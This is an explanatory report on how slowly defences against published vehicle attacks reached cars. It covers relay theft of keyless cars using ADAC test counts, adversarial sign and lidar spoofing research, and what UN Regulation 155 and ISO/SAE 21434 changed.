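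The table continues the series. The January 2022 count is from ADAC's *Diebstahl von Autos mit Keyless* (2022), and the other counts from 2020 to 2023 are from a list in *ADAC*, a page by Carlock Systems, which sells vehicle locks. The count at about 700 cars is from Auto-Medienportal, and the one at 732 is from Stuttgart Journal's *Fast jedes zweite Keyless-Auto lässt sich weiterhin illegal öffnen* (2026). The two latest rows are from Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* and Avto magazin's *Tatovi ne potrebujejo ne ključa ne razbitega stekla* (2026).

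| Date of count | Keyless cars tested since 2016 | Cars that resisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| April 2018 | over 180 | 1 | under 1% |
| 2019 | 237 | 3 | 1.3% |
| May 2020 | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| January 2021 | 405 | 11 | 2.7% |
| November 2021 | 486 | 21 | 4.3% |
| January 2022 | 501 | 24 | 4.8% |
| January 2023 | 567 | 29 | 5.1% |
| August 2023 | 616 | 44 | 7.1% |
| 2024 or later | about 700 | under 70 | just under 10% |
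| 2024 or later | 732 | 90 | 12% |
| June 2026 | over 800 | not given | about 15% |
| August 2026 | about 850 | about 140 | 16% |

These totals are cumulative, so a car that failed in 2016 still lowers the share in 2026. The differences between successive counts give a better idea of how new models were doing. Of the 123 cars added between the 2019 count and May 2020, only one resisted. Of the 256 added from then until August 2023, 40 resisted, or 16%. Of the 234 added from then until August 2026, about 96 resisted, or 41%.

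The last figure is approximate. The 2026 total is rounded, and the latest count of resistant cars includes any that the testers could not open, whereas earlier counts included only those they could neither open nor start. All the figures count models rather than sales, so a popular car has the same weight as one that few people buy. They also show resistance only to ADAC's equipment. Phone-based keys are spreading too, and ADAC says there are no independent tests from which to judge their security in general.

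### The conflicting figures of August 2026

The headline of ADAC's press release *Zehn Jahre Keyless-Test*, published on 18 August 2026, said that nearly half of the more than 850 vehicles in its database could still be opened illegally. A day later, *Keyless Go* (2026), in the Austrian motoring magazine Autorevue, reported that about 70% of the 850 cars were now better protected and about 30% still needed improvement. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Sicherheitslücke bei Autos* reported that about one in three could be started. Avto magazin, drawing on the German magazine auto motor und sport, gave much higher figures, reporting that testers had opened 710 (84%) of about 850 cars and then started 682 (80%).

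The 84% figure matches the June report that about 15% were adequately protected, and both clearly cover every car tested since 2016. The "nearly half" figure cannot cover the same cars, although Stuttgart Journal applies it to them. The same article reports that testers had already opened or started 642 cars when the database held 732, and those 642 alone are about three quarters of 850.

The lower figures most likely describe recent models. If testers could open nearly half of those and start about a third, roughly 70% could not be driven away, which would reconcile the headline with the two newspaper and magazine reports. This explanation also fits the cumulative counts. The testers failed to open about 41% of the models added over the past three years, and that share has been rising.

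"Better protected" may also include partial protection. A car with a motion-sensor key might count as improved even though testers can open it while the key is active, and 28 cars in the full count opened but did not start. Partial protection could explain the 70%, but not why testers could start only one car in three when the figure in the full count is 80%. The recent-models explanation is therefore more plausible, but the published figures do not settle the question. The 84% is the safer guide to older keyless cars on the road, and the true figure for new models is probably around half.

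### What pushed makers to act

Thieves were exploiting keyless technology well before the first defence shipped. In 2014 they stole more than 6,000 cars in London, up to 17 a day, according to Auto Express. The United Kingdom had 89,000 vehicle thefts by all methods in 2017, according to Verdict. In Germany, thefts of insured cars rose by almost 20% in 2023, to 14,585, Auto-Medienportal reported. In the Netherlands, 59% of the passenger cars stolen in 2025 had keyless entry.

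None of these figures isolates relay theft, because thieves can also take keyless cars by other methods. The Dutch share is also hard to interpret without knowing how many Dutch cars are keyless. The figures do show that owners and insurers had reason to complain, but the maker of a stolen car does not normally pay for the loss. Owners may also have trouble claiming on their insurance, because a relay attack leaves no sign of a break-in and can make an honest claim look like fraud.

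Insurers can pass some of this pressure on to makers through security ratings. In 2019 Thatcham Research, the British insurers' research centre, began publishing ratings that marked down new cars vulnerable to relay attacks. Jaguar Land Rover had fitted UWB the year before, so the ratings cannot explain the first adoption, though they may have encouraged later ones. ADAC also put pressure on makers by naming the models that failed. According to Auto-Medienportal, it called on makers to sell only theft-proof keyless systems.

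Carmakers' responses varied widely. Autorevue reports that the Volkswagen group followed Jaguar Land Rover in 2019, with cars including the Golf 8 and Skoda Octavia, and that BMW, Hyundai, Kia, Mercedes and others now sell models with better protection. But ADAC had found no protection in any model it tested from 17 makes, among them BYD, Fiat, Honda, Opel, Subaru and Tesla. Other cars from these makes may be protected, since the Teslas on the list, for instance, were an older Model S and a Model X.

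### What held them back

UWB has to be built into the car as well as the key. Independent firms sell retrofit kits for some Audi, Seat, Skoda, Mercedes and Volkswagen models, but the installer has to fit new outer door handles, antennas under the body, in the cabin and in the boot, and the wiring to connect them. The parts alone cost more than €1,000, though the finished system is in principle as secure as the factory version. Car makers do not support a retrofit with original parts.

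The extra cost on a production line is probably much lower, since a new keyless car needs door handles, antennas and wiring anyway. Makers rarely disclose what such parts cost them. But even a small addition matters on a feature that, according to TCS, small-car buyers could get for a few hundred Swiss francs. Buyers notice the convenience immediately but usually can't tell whether the key measures distance, so a maker that spends more on security may gain few sales. A motion sensor was an attractive compromise because makers had to change only the key.

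New radio hardware also tends to arrive with a new generation of a model. ADAC could open and start Audi A3s first registered in 2015 and 2017, but not the A3 sold from 2020, which had UWB. Someone who bought the old version in its last year would have missed the protection by a few months and could not get it from Audi afterwards. The change can be quicker once a company commits to it. Jaguar Land Rover had UWB in a few models in 2018 and, according to Which?, in all its new keyless models registered in 2021.

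### How long the delay has been

The first product came seven years after the 2011 publication. The date of any private warning to the makers is not known, so the full delay may have been longer. Francillon and colleagues also noted that earlier literature had discussed such attacks as a possibility but had not shown that they worked on modern cars.

Jaguar Land Rover took ten years after the method was published to protect all its new vehicles against relay attacks. The industry as a whole still hasn't done so after more than 15 years, since testers could open a large share of recent models in August 2026. When it does may depend partly on whether authorities interpret R155 as requiring this protection.

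The time from the attack's publication until half the keyless cars in use are protected cannot be measured, because ADAC tests car models and nobody publishes a count of protected cars on the road. If every new keyless car in Europe had UWB from 2027, half of those in use would have it by around 2039, according to the fleet model. The cars already sold with UWB would bring that date forward somewhat, but it would still be more than two decades after the attack was published.

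## Have defences against published attacks on self-driving sensors reached vehicles?

Some defences have reached vehicles, mostly through features that engineers added for other reasons. Lidar makers vary the timing of their laser pulses so that neighbouring units do not interfere with one another, and some cars' software keeps a road sign in memory after the camera stops detecting it. Both features block some published attacks but not others. Outside researchers have found little evidence of defences designed specifically against these attacks, although they can see only part of what manufacturers do.

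Attacks on sensors are more like relay theft than like flaws in telematics units or cloud services. The attacker presents the car with a physical sign, laser pulse or radio signal, so there is often no faulty code to correct. Relay theft had thousands of victims, but in 2020 Pham and Xiong knew of no significant attack on a publicly deployed automated vehicle, so manufacturers have had to judge the danger from experiments.

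### What the 2020 finding rests on

Pham and Xiong found no strong connection between research and industry, and saw no evidence that manufacturers had updated cars on the market to resist the newer attacks. To learn what industry was doing, they searched for documents that companies had published. The most substantial was a July 2019 white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, by 11 companies including Audi, BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu. It recommended training developers in security, reviewing code, trying to break into systems before release and updating them afterwards. An appendix gave guidelines for choosing training data and checking machine-learning models.

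The robotaxi company Waymo had also published a safety report, which described redundant security measures for critical systems and limits on communication between them, but not how Waymo had built either. Pham and Xiong found no comparable report from Ford, Lyft, Uber or Volvo, the other members of Waymo's industry coalition.

Documents like these describe a company's procedures but cannot show whether a particular car would recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. A company may also prefer not to tell attackers how its defences work. Its silence is stronger evidence that it has no defence if companies with defences usually describe them in public. Suppose half of all companies have a defence, nine in ten of those keep it secret, and companies without one have nothing to publish. The chance that a silent company has a defence is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or 47%, only slightly below the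 initial 50%. Pham and Xiong acknowledged that they might have missed unpublished work.

Industry also had little finished research to adopt. Researchers reported that many defences had been tested only in theory or in unrealistic simulations. Some of the attacks were also unproven. One team had failed to feed false signals to the radar of a Tesla Model S.

### How the attacks work

Cars recognise signs with a neural network, software that has learned from many labelled images which patterns of pixels indicate which sign. An attacker with a copy of such a network can calculate which small changes to an image make the network more likely to misread it, then print those changes as stickers. If the stickers are put on a stop sign, people still see a stop sign with some marks on it.

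In the best-known experiment, which Pham and Xiong describe, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put small black and white stickers on stop signs. A leading recognition algorithm failed to recognise the signs in every laboratory test and 84.8% of the time from a moving vehicle. The vehicle was an ordinary car carrying a camera, so the mistakes did not affect how it drove. A year earlier, another team had photographed doctored stop signs 180 times from a moving car, and the team's network classified most of them correctly.

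Later attacks do not need stickers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which the software read as 80 km/h. Another attack uses patches that affect recognition only when a car's headlights shine on them at night.

Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. An attacker who fires a pulse into the sensor at the right moment can create a point where there is nothing, and shifting the pulse by one nanosecond moves that point by 15 cm. Enough false points in the right places look like a car or a wall. The attacker can also hide a real object by flooding the sensor with pulses, which randomly scatters the points that should outline the object.

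A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A nearby transmitter can imitate those signals and shift the calculated position. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) explains that the vehicle may then leave its route. *PaniCar* (2025) cites public demonstrations, including one by the security firm Regulus, which reported that false signals had made a Tesla Model 3 turn off a highway on its own. Pham and Xiong listed two spoofing methods from 2019 for which they could find no effective countermeasure.

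### What the proposed defences cost

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) reviews 237 papers published up to May 2025 and rates the main families of defence for camera-based systems. Its efficiency ratings refer to the computing power and memory a defence needs.

| Defence | How it works | Speed in use | Copes with new attacks | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
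| Adversarial training | Adds doctored images to the training data | High | Low | Low |
| Input pre-processing | Resizes, crops or cleans the image before recognition | High | Low | High |
| Model ensembles | Combine the answers of several networks | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Detection | Flags inputs that look abnormal or break physical rules | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Certified defences | Prove that changes below a set size cannot alter the answer | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
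| Unified frameworks | Combine methods, such as detection and recovery | High | High | Moderate |

Pre-processing, the least demanding option, often fails once attackers design around it. Certified defences offer proof only within limits. PatchCleanser, for example, covers patches of up to 2% of the image. The reviewers rate unified frameworks highest, but the ratings are their own judgements and the category includes one of their own methods. They also found that researchers had tested most defences under a narrow range of physical conditions. This table does not show how any of the methods performs on a wet road at dusk.

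Limits on laser power constrain lidar defences. A unit could mark its pulses with a more complex code and reject any signal that lacks it, but that requires more pulses. Doubling the number of pulses in the same period would double the laser power, which may endanger people's eyes. Using more of a limited power budget for the code would also shorten the sensor's range.

Software defences avoid that problem but have others. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes recovering the true scene from the full returning light signal, because false points look statistically the same as real ones once the sensor has converted the signal into points. Lidar suppliers would probably have to make that raw signal available for this to work.

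The cheapest way to protect a car's position estimate is to check it against sensors the car already has. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a system that finds a vehicle's position by matching lidar scans, and a way to detect the attack by comparing the system's output with readings from the vehicle's motion sensors. A similar comparison might also expose some false satellite positions.

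### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition. Two later papers each tested attacks on only one vehicle, and one did not name the vehicle. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, reported the first broad test.

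The team borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. By agreement with the manufacturers, they named five candidates without saying which four they had used: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The team tried three published sticker attacks on each pair, and designed each attack on two publicly available networks because the cars' own software was secret. They tested each of the 30 combinations in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons.

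| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018), from Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. Laboratory results were a poor guide to which attacks would work, since the one with the highest published success rate failed in every test.

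The 6.7% average is better evidence than any single 0% result. An attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Across all the failed combinations, however, the team recorded 84 drives without a success. The slow speed may also have helped the cars resist the attacks, because a camera has longer to detect a sign at 5 mph than at 30.

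Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The true share is probably much lower, because the estimate counts every sale by five candidate brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Remembered signs

The team mainly attributes the low success rate to the cars' software storing signs it has already detected. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, whereas ordinary tracking software drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

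To hide a sign from such a car, stickers must work at every moment when the camera might recognise it. To make the car see a sign that doesn't exist, a fake needs to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *x* at each of *m* independent moments, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *x*<sup>*m*</sup>

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the stickers hide the sign 3% of the time, while a fake sign succeeds 97% of the time. An attack that works on an average of 50% of individual camera images can therefore fail or succeed almost always, depending on whether the attacker wants to hide a sign or fake one.

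Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks with a more detailed version of this model. When the attacker knew the network, RP₂ hid a stop sign in 57% of images on average but in under 7% of complete approaches. It worked well from 20 metres or more but poorly between 5 and 10 metres, where the car had another chance to see the sign. When the attacker did not know the network, SIB succeeded in 12% of attempts to hide a sign and 64% of attempts to create a false one.

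The commercial tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so the 6.7% figure is not evidence that cars resist fake ones. A car that remembers what it sees may even be easier to fool with a fake sign. Memory also doesn't fully explain the test results, because the car without it resisted every attack too, and the car that failed to see the stop sign had it. Differences between the cars' secret networks and the public ones probably mattered as well.

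### From a missed sign to a missed stop

An attack can make a vehicle's recognition fail, and the vehicle may still behave correctly. Security researchers call the recognition failure a component-level success. They call an attack a system-level success only if it changes what the whole vehicle does, for example by making it run a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured the difference for stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*

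Researchers filmed doctored stop signs as a driver would see them at the roadside, at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each neural network recognised them. They then fed those rates into a driving simulator with software for tracking, planning and control, and ran it ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The five pairings of attack and network had an average success rate of about 45% when the networks were tested alone, and the best reached 71%, but none made the simulated car run a stop sign.

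The attacks worked mainly at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. In one case, the network still recognised the doctored sign in 90.4% of images taken between 15 and 20 metres away. At that speed, a car covers those five metres in 0.37 seconds, during which a camera taking 20 images a second records about seven. If the images were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven would be 0.096<sup>7</sup>, less than one in ten million. Neighbouring images are not fully independent, but the calculation shows why missing the sign in an occasional image makes little difference.

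The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter for braking, and the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The original attacks had failed partly because they were not designed for those distances, so a manufacturer could not safely conclude from their failure that the whole method was harmless. The improved attack has not been tried on a commercial car, and the researchers have not shown that it works on networks they did not have access to.

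Some attacks affect steering directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Automatic emergency braking or an attentive driver might prevent other accidents, though a robotaxi has no driver to intervene. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) examines both safeguards on the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot, and notes that nobody had evaluated earlier defences on commercial systems.

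### Newer lidar units

Lidar has a clearer history of partial improvement. Researchers first demonstrated false lidar returns in 2015, and for years they tested their attacks almost entirely on one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) examined nine lidar models, three older and six newer. The researchers' improved optics and electronics let them place more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16 in a chosen pattern, compared with about 200 in earlier work.

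The researchers could not draw such patterns on any other unit they tested for this attack. Five of the newer models varied the timing of their pulses, and another, the Hesai XT32, sent pulses in pairs whose spacing worked as a fingerprint. How well the timing defence worked depended on how much the timing varied. It typically displaced false points by 33 metres on one sensor, but by only 1.5 metres on another. The fingerprint let through about 113 false points, probably because its designers meant it to prevent interference between sensors, not to stop an attacker.

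Both features make it hard to create a convincing fake object, but hiding a real one requires less precision. The researchers could scatter the points across an area large enough for five cars by firing pulses faster than the sensor did, without knowing its timing. Fingerprinting greatly weakened this attack at first. A later version got round fingerprinting by firing even faster in short bursts, which let the laser cool between them.

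Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the attack on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. An infrared camera and a motorised mount kept the laser aimed at a lidar on the roof of a car approaching at up to 60 km/h. On a newer sensor without fingerprinting, at least 96% of attempts hid a pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at 60 km/h excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres.

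Results for a sensor with fingerprinting are harder to interpret. The attack hid the pedestrian in every attempt at 40 metres or more, but in only half of those at 20 to 30 metres. At that closer range, the software also missed the pedestrian about half the time without an attack, so the attack may have had no effect there.

The team also attacked a small research vehicle driving itself with the open-source software Autoware. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres from an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car, at a speed the researchers had limited to 5 km/h for safety. The attack therefore worked against a complete driving system, but the vehicle was not a commercial product, and its older lidar had neither of the newer protections.

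A commercial robotaxi also combines lidar with cameras and radar, which may detect what the lidar misses. *SoK* (2025), a survey ("systematisation of knowledge") of how sensor attacks lead to accidents, says that hiding an object causes a collision only if, among other conditions, the vehicle relies mainly on lidar when it combines sensor data and the attack continues without long gaps. Combining sensors is not a complete defence, however. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that keeps false lidar points consistent with the camera image. Its designers tested it on five models that combine lidar and camera data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on perception, concludes that combining sensor data is the stage that matters most for safety but has received the least adversarial testing.

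### What has changed since 2020

The newer surveys confirm part of Pham and Xiong's finding. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that researchers had studied attacks on perception extensively but had often neglected working defences and the effects on vehicle control. Recent attack papers still tend to leave defences to later work. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors can fool lidar and proposes countermeasures, but does not build them into a working vehicle. The gap between research and industry remains wide partly because academic work often stops before it reaches a stage that manufacturers could use.

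The surveys disagree about lidar and satellite navigation. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call industry practice for detecting and limiting attacks on them relatively mature. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* cites the tests on newer sensors as proof that no existing protection is sufficient to prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. Measurements support the second view for lidar, but there are no comparable tests of commercial vehicles to settle the question for satellite navigation.

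Surveys of people in the field suggest that industry worries less about these attacks than academics do. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 26% of follow-up responses raised attacks as a concern, and 84% of the people who gave those responses were academics, which is consistent with 16 out of 19 people. Its conclusion that industry is less concerned would be stronger if academics were a minority of all respondents. Machine-learning practitioners outside the car industry show a similar pattern. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 72 of them that found low awareness of security threats, because employers prioritised making products work.

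### Neglect, judgement and secrecy

The clearest evidence of neglect is the car that failed to detect an altered stop sign. One of the two attacks that fooled it dated from 2018, at least five years before the car's model year, and it worked every time. Wang and colleagues tested their whole set of signs in little more than two hours per car, so a manufacturer could run the same check before every launch. A manufacturer may have decided that a missed sign mattered little because the driver was still responsible for stopping. That would be reasonable for a system that only displays the sign on the dashboard, but much less so for one that brakes for it.

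Giving low priority to attacks that hide road signs from a car was otherwise defensible. Most of the published attacks failed on real cars, and someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign. This reasoning is weaker for attacks that make a car detect a false sign, which should in theory be easier to carry out and which the broad commercial test did not cover.

For lidar, four years passed between the first demonstrated attack, in 2015, and the earliest of the newer units that Sato and colleagues tested, which dates from 2019. This gap does not show how quickly makers responded to the attack, because they added the protection in the newer units to prevent interference. Some weakness remains, partly because eye safety limits how far makers can strengthen the pulses. Researchers have now built a motorised laser that tracks a car moving at 60 km/h, so a robotaxi company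 can no longer dismiss the attack as impossible outside the laboratory, although it is reasonable to doubt that many attackers would build such a device.

Most of the answer is not public. No published test covers a commercial robotaxi with all its sensors working together, and the companies do not describe their defences in enough detail for anyone to check. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to all four manufacturers but agreed not to identify the vulnerable car, so its owners cannot find out whether the maker has fixed it.

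## What did UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 change?

R155, the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, made protection against attacks a condition of selling new cars in the European Union and several other markets. Since July 2024, makers selling there have needed an audited process for handling attacks and official approval of each model's security. Makers withdrew several older models from the EU market rather than pay for the changes. It is still unclear whether published attacks now lead to fixes any sooner. The regulation does not explicitly require protection against relay attacks.

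### What R155 requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), under which a national approval authority examines both the company and each vehicle type the company wants to sell.

The company must run a cybersecurity management system (CSMS), a set of processes for finding and treating risks, testing vehicles and watching for new attacks. These processes must cover development, production and a post-production phase that lasts until no vehicles of the type remain on the road. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for at most three years. It may check the company again at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

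For each vehicle type, the company must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against those it finds and test the protections. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, checks the documents and then tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the measures they describe. It tests only a sample of these measures, focusing on those that address risks the company's own assessment rates as high. The authority must refuse approval if the company ignored a listed threat, left an identified risk without proportionate protection or did too little testing.

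Annex 5 lists about 70 examples of vulnerabilities and attack methods. Several known attacks fit its entries. The OnStar attack used a communication channel to inject code, and false satellite signals are a form of message spoofing. The list also includes interference with sensors, but not doctored road signs. Companies must still consider any relevant risk that isn't listed. The annex pairs the threats with mitigations, most of them broad, such as access control or secure storage of keys. If a listed mitigation doesn't suit the risk, the company must find another.

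After approval, the company must keep monitoring cars on the road and deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", for which the regulation sets no number of days. At least once a year, the company must report to the authority on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The authority can order the company to correct a protection that has failed. If the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the company's certificate, and the company can then lose its approvals for the vehicle types that depend on that certificate. CAR magazine's *Cybersecurity and car thefts* (2024) reports a possible fine of €30,000 for every non-compliant vehicle sold.

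The regulation covers suppliers only indirectly. According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) compared 16 standards and regulations and found that enforcement against suppliers often depends on the manufacturer's leverage over them. A small car maker that buys the same Bluetooth software as its larger rivals may therefore have little influence over when a patch arrives.

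A companion regulation, R156, requires a similar certified management system for software updates, which deliver most software repairs to cars already on the road.

### Fourteen years from warning to rule

Regulators took much longer to respond to the 2010 research than General Motors took to repair OnStar. The table counts time from the researchers' private warning in spring 2010. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 155 de la Comisión Económica para Europa (CEPE)* (2021) gives the date R155 came into force, and Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* gives the two EU deadlines. GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity* (2020), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, covers the adopted proposal. Czekster's *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) gives the dates of the two industry documents.

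| Date | Step | Years since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SAE J3061, an industry guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity | about 6 |
| 2020 | Adoption of R155 | about 10 |
| January 2021 | R155 comes into force | almost 11 |
| 2021 | ISO/SAE 21434, which replaced J3061 | about 11 |
| July 2022 | R155 mandatory for new vehicle types in the EU | 12 |
| July 2024 | R155 mandatory for all new vehicles in the EU | 14 |

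A lack of methods does not explain the wait. Czekster's timeline begins with EVITA, a project that started work on security risk assessment for vehicle electronics in 2009, before anyone had warned General Motors.

Europe's cars are 12.5 years old on average, so it will take until around the start of 2037, almost 27 years after the warning, for half of them to be newer than the July 2024 deadline. Approved models will make up half the fleet somewhat sooner, because some were sold before the deadline.

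### A risk assessment, step by step

R155 requires a risk assessment but leaves the method to the company. Most makers follow ISO/SAE 21434, whose procedure is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out its steps and example scores. Czekster notes that companies rarely share their real assessments because these could help attackers and competitors. The example below therefore applies the standard's scales to the OnStar attack, with scores chosen for illustration.

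1. **Asset.** The engineers list what needs protection. Here it is the messages that the telematics unit sends to the rest of the car, and the property at stake is their integrity.
2. **Damage scenario.** They describe the harm to road users. The brakes do not respond at motorway speed, and the car hits another vehicle.
3. **Threat scenario.** They describe how someone could cause that harm. An attacker takes over the telematics unit and forges messages to the brake unit.
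4. **Impact.** They rate the harm as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A crash at motorway speed is severe for safety.
5. **Attack path.** They trace the attacker's actions in order. The attacker calls the car's modem, plays a sound that loads new software into the unit, and uses the unit to send forged messages over the CAN bus.
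6. **Feasibility.** They rate how easily someone could follow that path, from very low to high.
7. **Risk value.** They combine impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
8. **Treatment.** They decide what to do about the risk.

For step 6, one of the standard's example methods adds up points for the effort an attack requires. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The next table shows two scores for the OnStar attack, one for someone who has to invent it and one for someone who can follow a published description.

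| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one month: 4 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 25 | 10 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |

The standard's example matrix then gives the risk value. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the matrix as follows.

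| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The OnStar attack has a risk value of 2 before publication and 5 afterwards, although nothing in the car has changed.

The result also depends on which of the example methods the engineers choose. A simpler one rates attacks only by where the attacker has to be. It rates any attack over a network as highly feasible and any attack that needs physical access as having very low feasibility. By that method, the OnStar attack would have scored 5 from the start. Two companies could therefore follow the same standard, examine the same unit and reach scores at opposite ends of the scale.

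Some differences in scores are smaller. In the standard's worked example, an attacker switches off a headlamp through the navigation unit, and the risk value is 4. Marques and colleagues scored the same attack at 3, using a method based on a public catalogue of attack patterns.

The simpler method's weakness is clearest for physical attacks. Breier and Hou point out that it gives a key shared by the whole fleet and exposed through an open debug port the same rating as a key inside a specially secured chip. A company relying on this method would have no reason to close the port.

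### What happens when someone publishes an attack

R155 requires a company to monitor for new attacks. When it finds one, it has to check whether its existing protections still work and score the attack path again to keep its risk assessment current.

Breier and Hou show that publication can abruptly change the feasibility score of an attack on vehicle hardware. The first attacker may need weeks or months to study a component, but later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. Breier and Hou scored four such attacks under different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and access. The feasibility rating of three attacks changed with the assumptions, and one of these received every rating from very low to high. If that attack had a major impact, its risk value would range from 1 to 4.

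Organisations that certify smart cards handle this better. Unlike ISO/SAE 21434, they score the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, so they can see in advance that a design would become easy to attack once someone published the method.

Once the company has a new risk value, it has four options. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, such as the function that the attacker uses, reduce it with a repair or an extra barrier, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes acceptance as the option for cases where both impact and feasibility are low. A company that accepts a risk because of certain assumptions records its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can monitor in case the assumptions stop being true.

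In the example, a company might have accepted the OnStar risk at a value of 2, on the grounds that few people could carry out the attack, but accepting it at 5 would be hard to defend. R155 also limits the risks a company can accept, because the authority must refuse approval if proportionate protection is missing. But the company first judges what is proportionate, and the authority focuses its tests on risks the company rated as high. A company that underrates a risk is therefore less likely to treat it, and the authority is less likely to test for it.

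### Models that left the European market

The regulation's most visible effect was that carmakers were dropping older models just before the July 2024 deadline. Kaufmann (2024), in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, reported that Volkswagen was dropping the Up, a small car, and the Transporter 6.1 van. Porsche was withdrawing the petrol Macan and the 718 Boxster and Cayman from the EU. Audi, Renault and Smart also planned to stop making older models.

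The companies gave cost as the main reason. Thomas Schäfer, head of the Volkswagen brand, said it would otherwise have had to install a completely new electronic architecture. A spokeswoman for Volkswagen's van division said the Transporter had too little time left to justify the investment and its successors were already on sale. Mercedes-Benz expected no effect on its model range, because all of its electronic architectures met the requirements.

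Most of the withdrawn cars were old designs. *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (Hogg, 2024) reports that the Up had been on sale for 12 years. It isn't always clear that R155 caused the withdrawal. CAR magazine attributes the end of the Renault Zoe to R155, while Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations* attributes it to a separate package of EU safety rules.

Porsche told Autocar that it could not apply the required processes to the 718 because they did not exist when it developed the car, but denied that this made its older cars insecure. The regulation allowed for such cases. For types first approved before July 2024, a company that could not have developed the car under a CSMS had to show instead that it had adequately considered cybersecurity at the time. It could also replace a listed mitigation that was not technically feasible. Even so, several makers found compliance too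 expensive.

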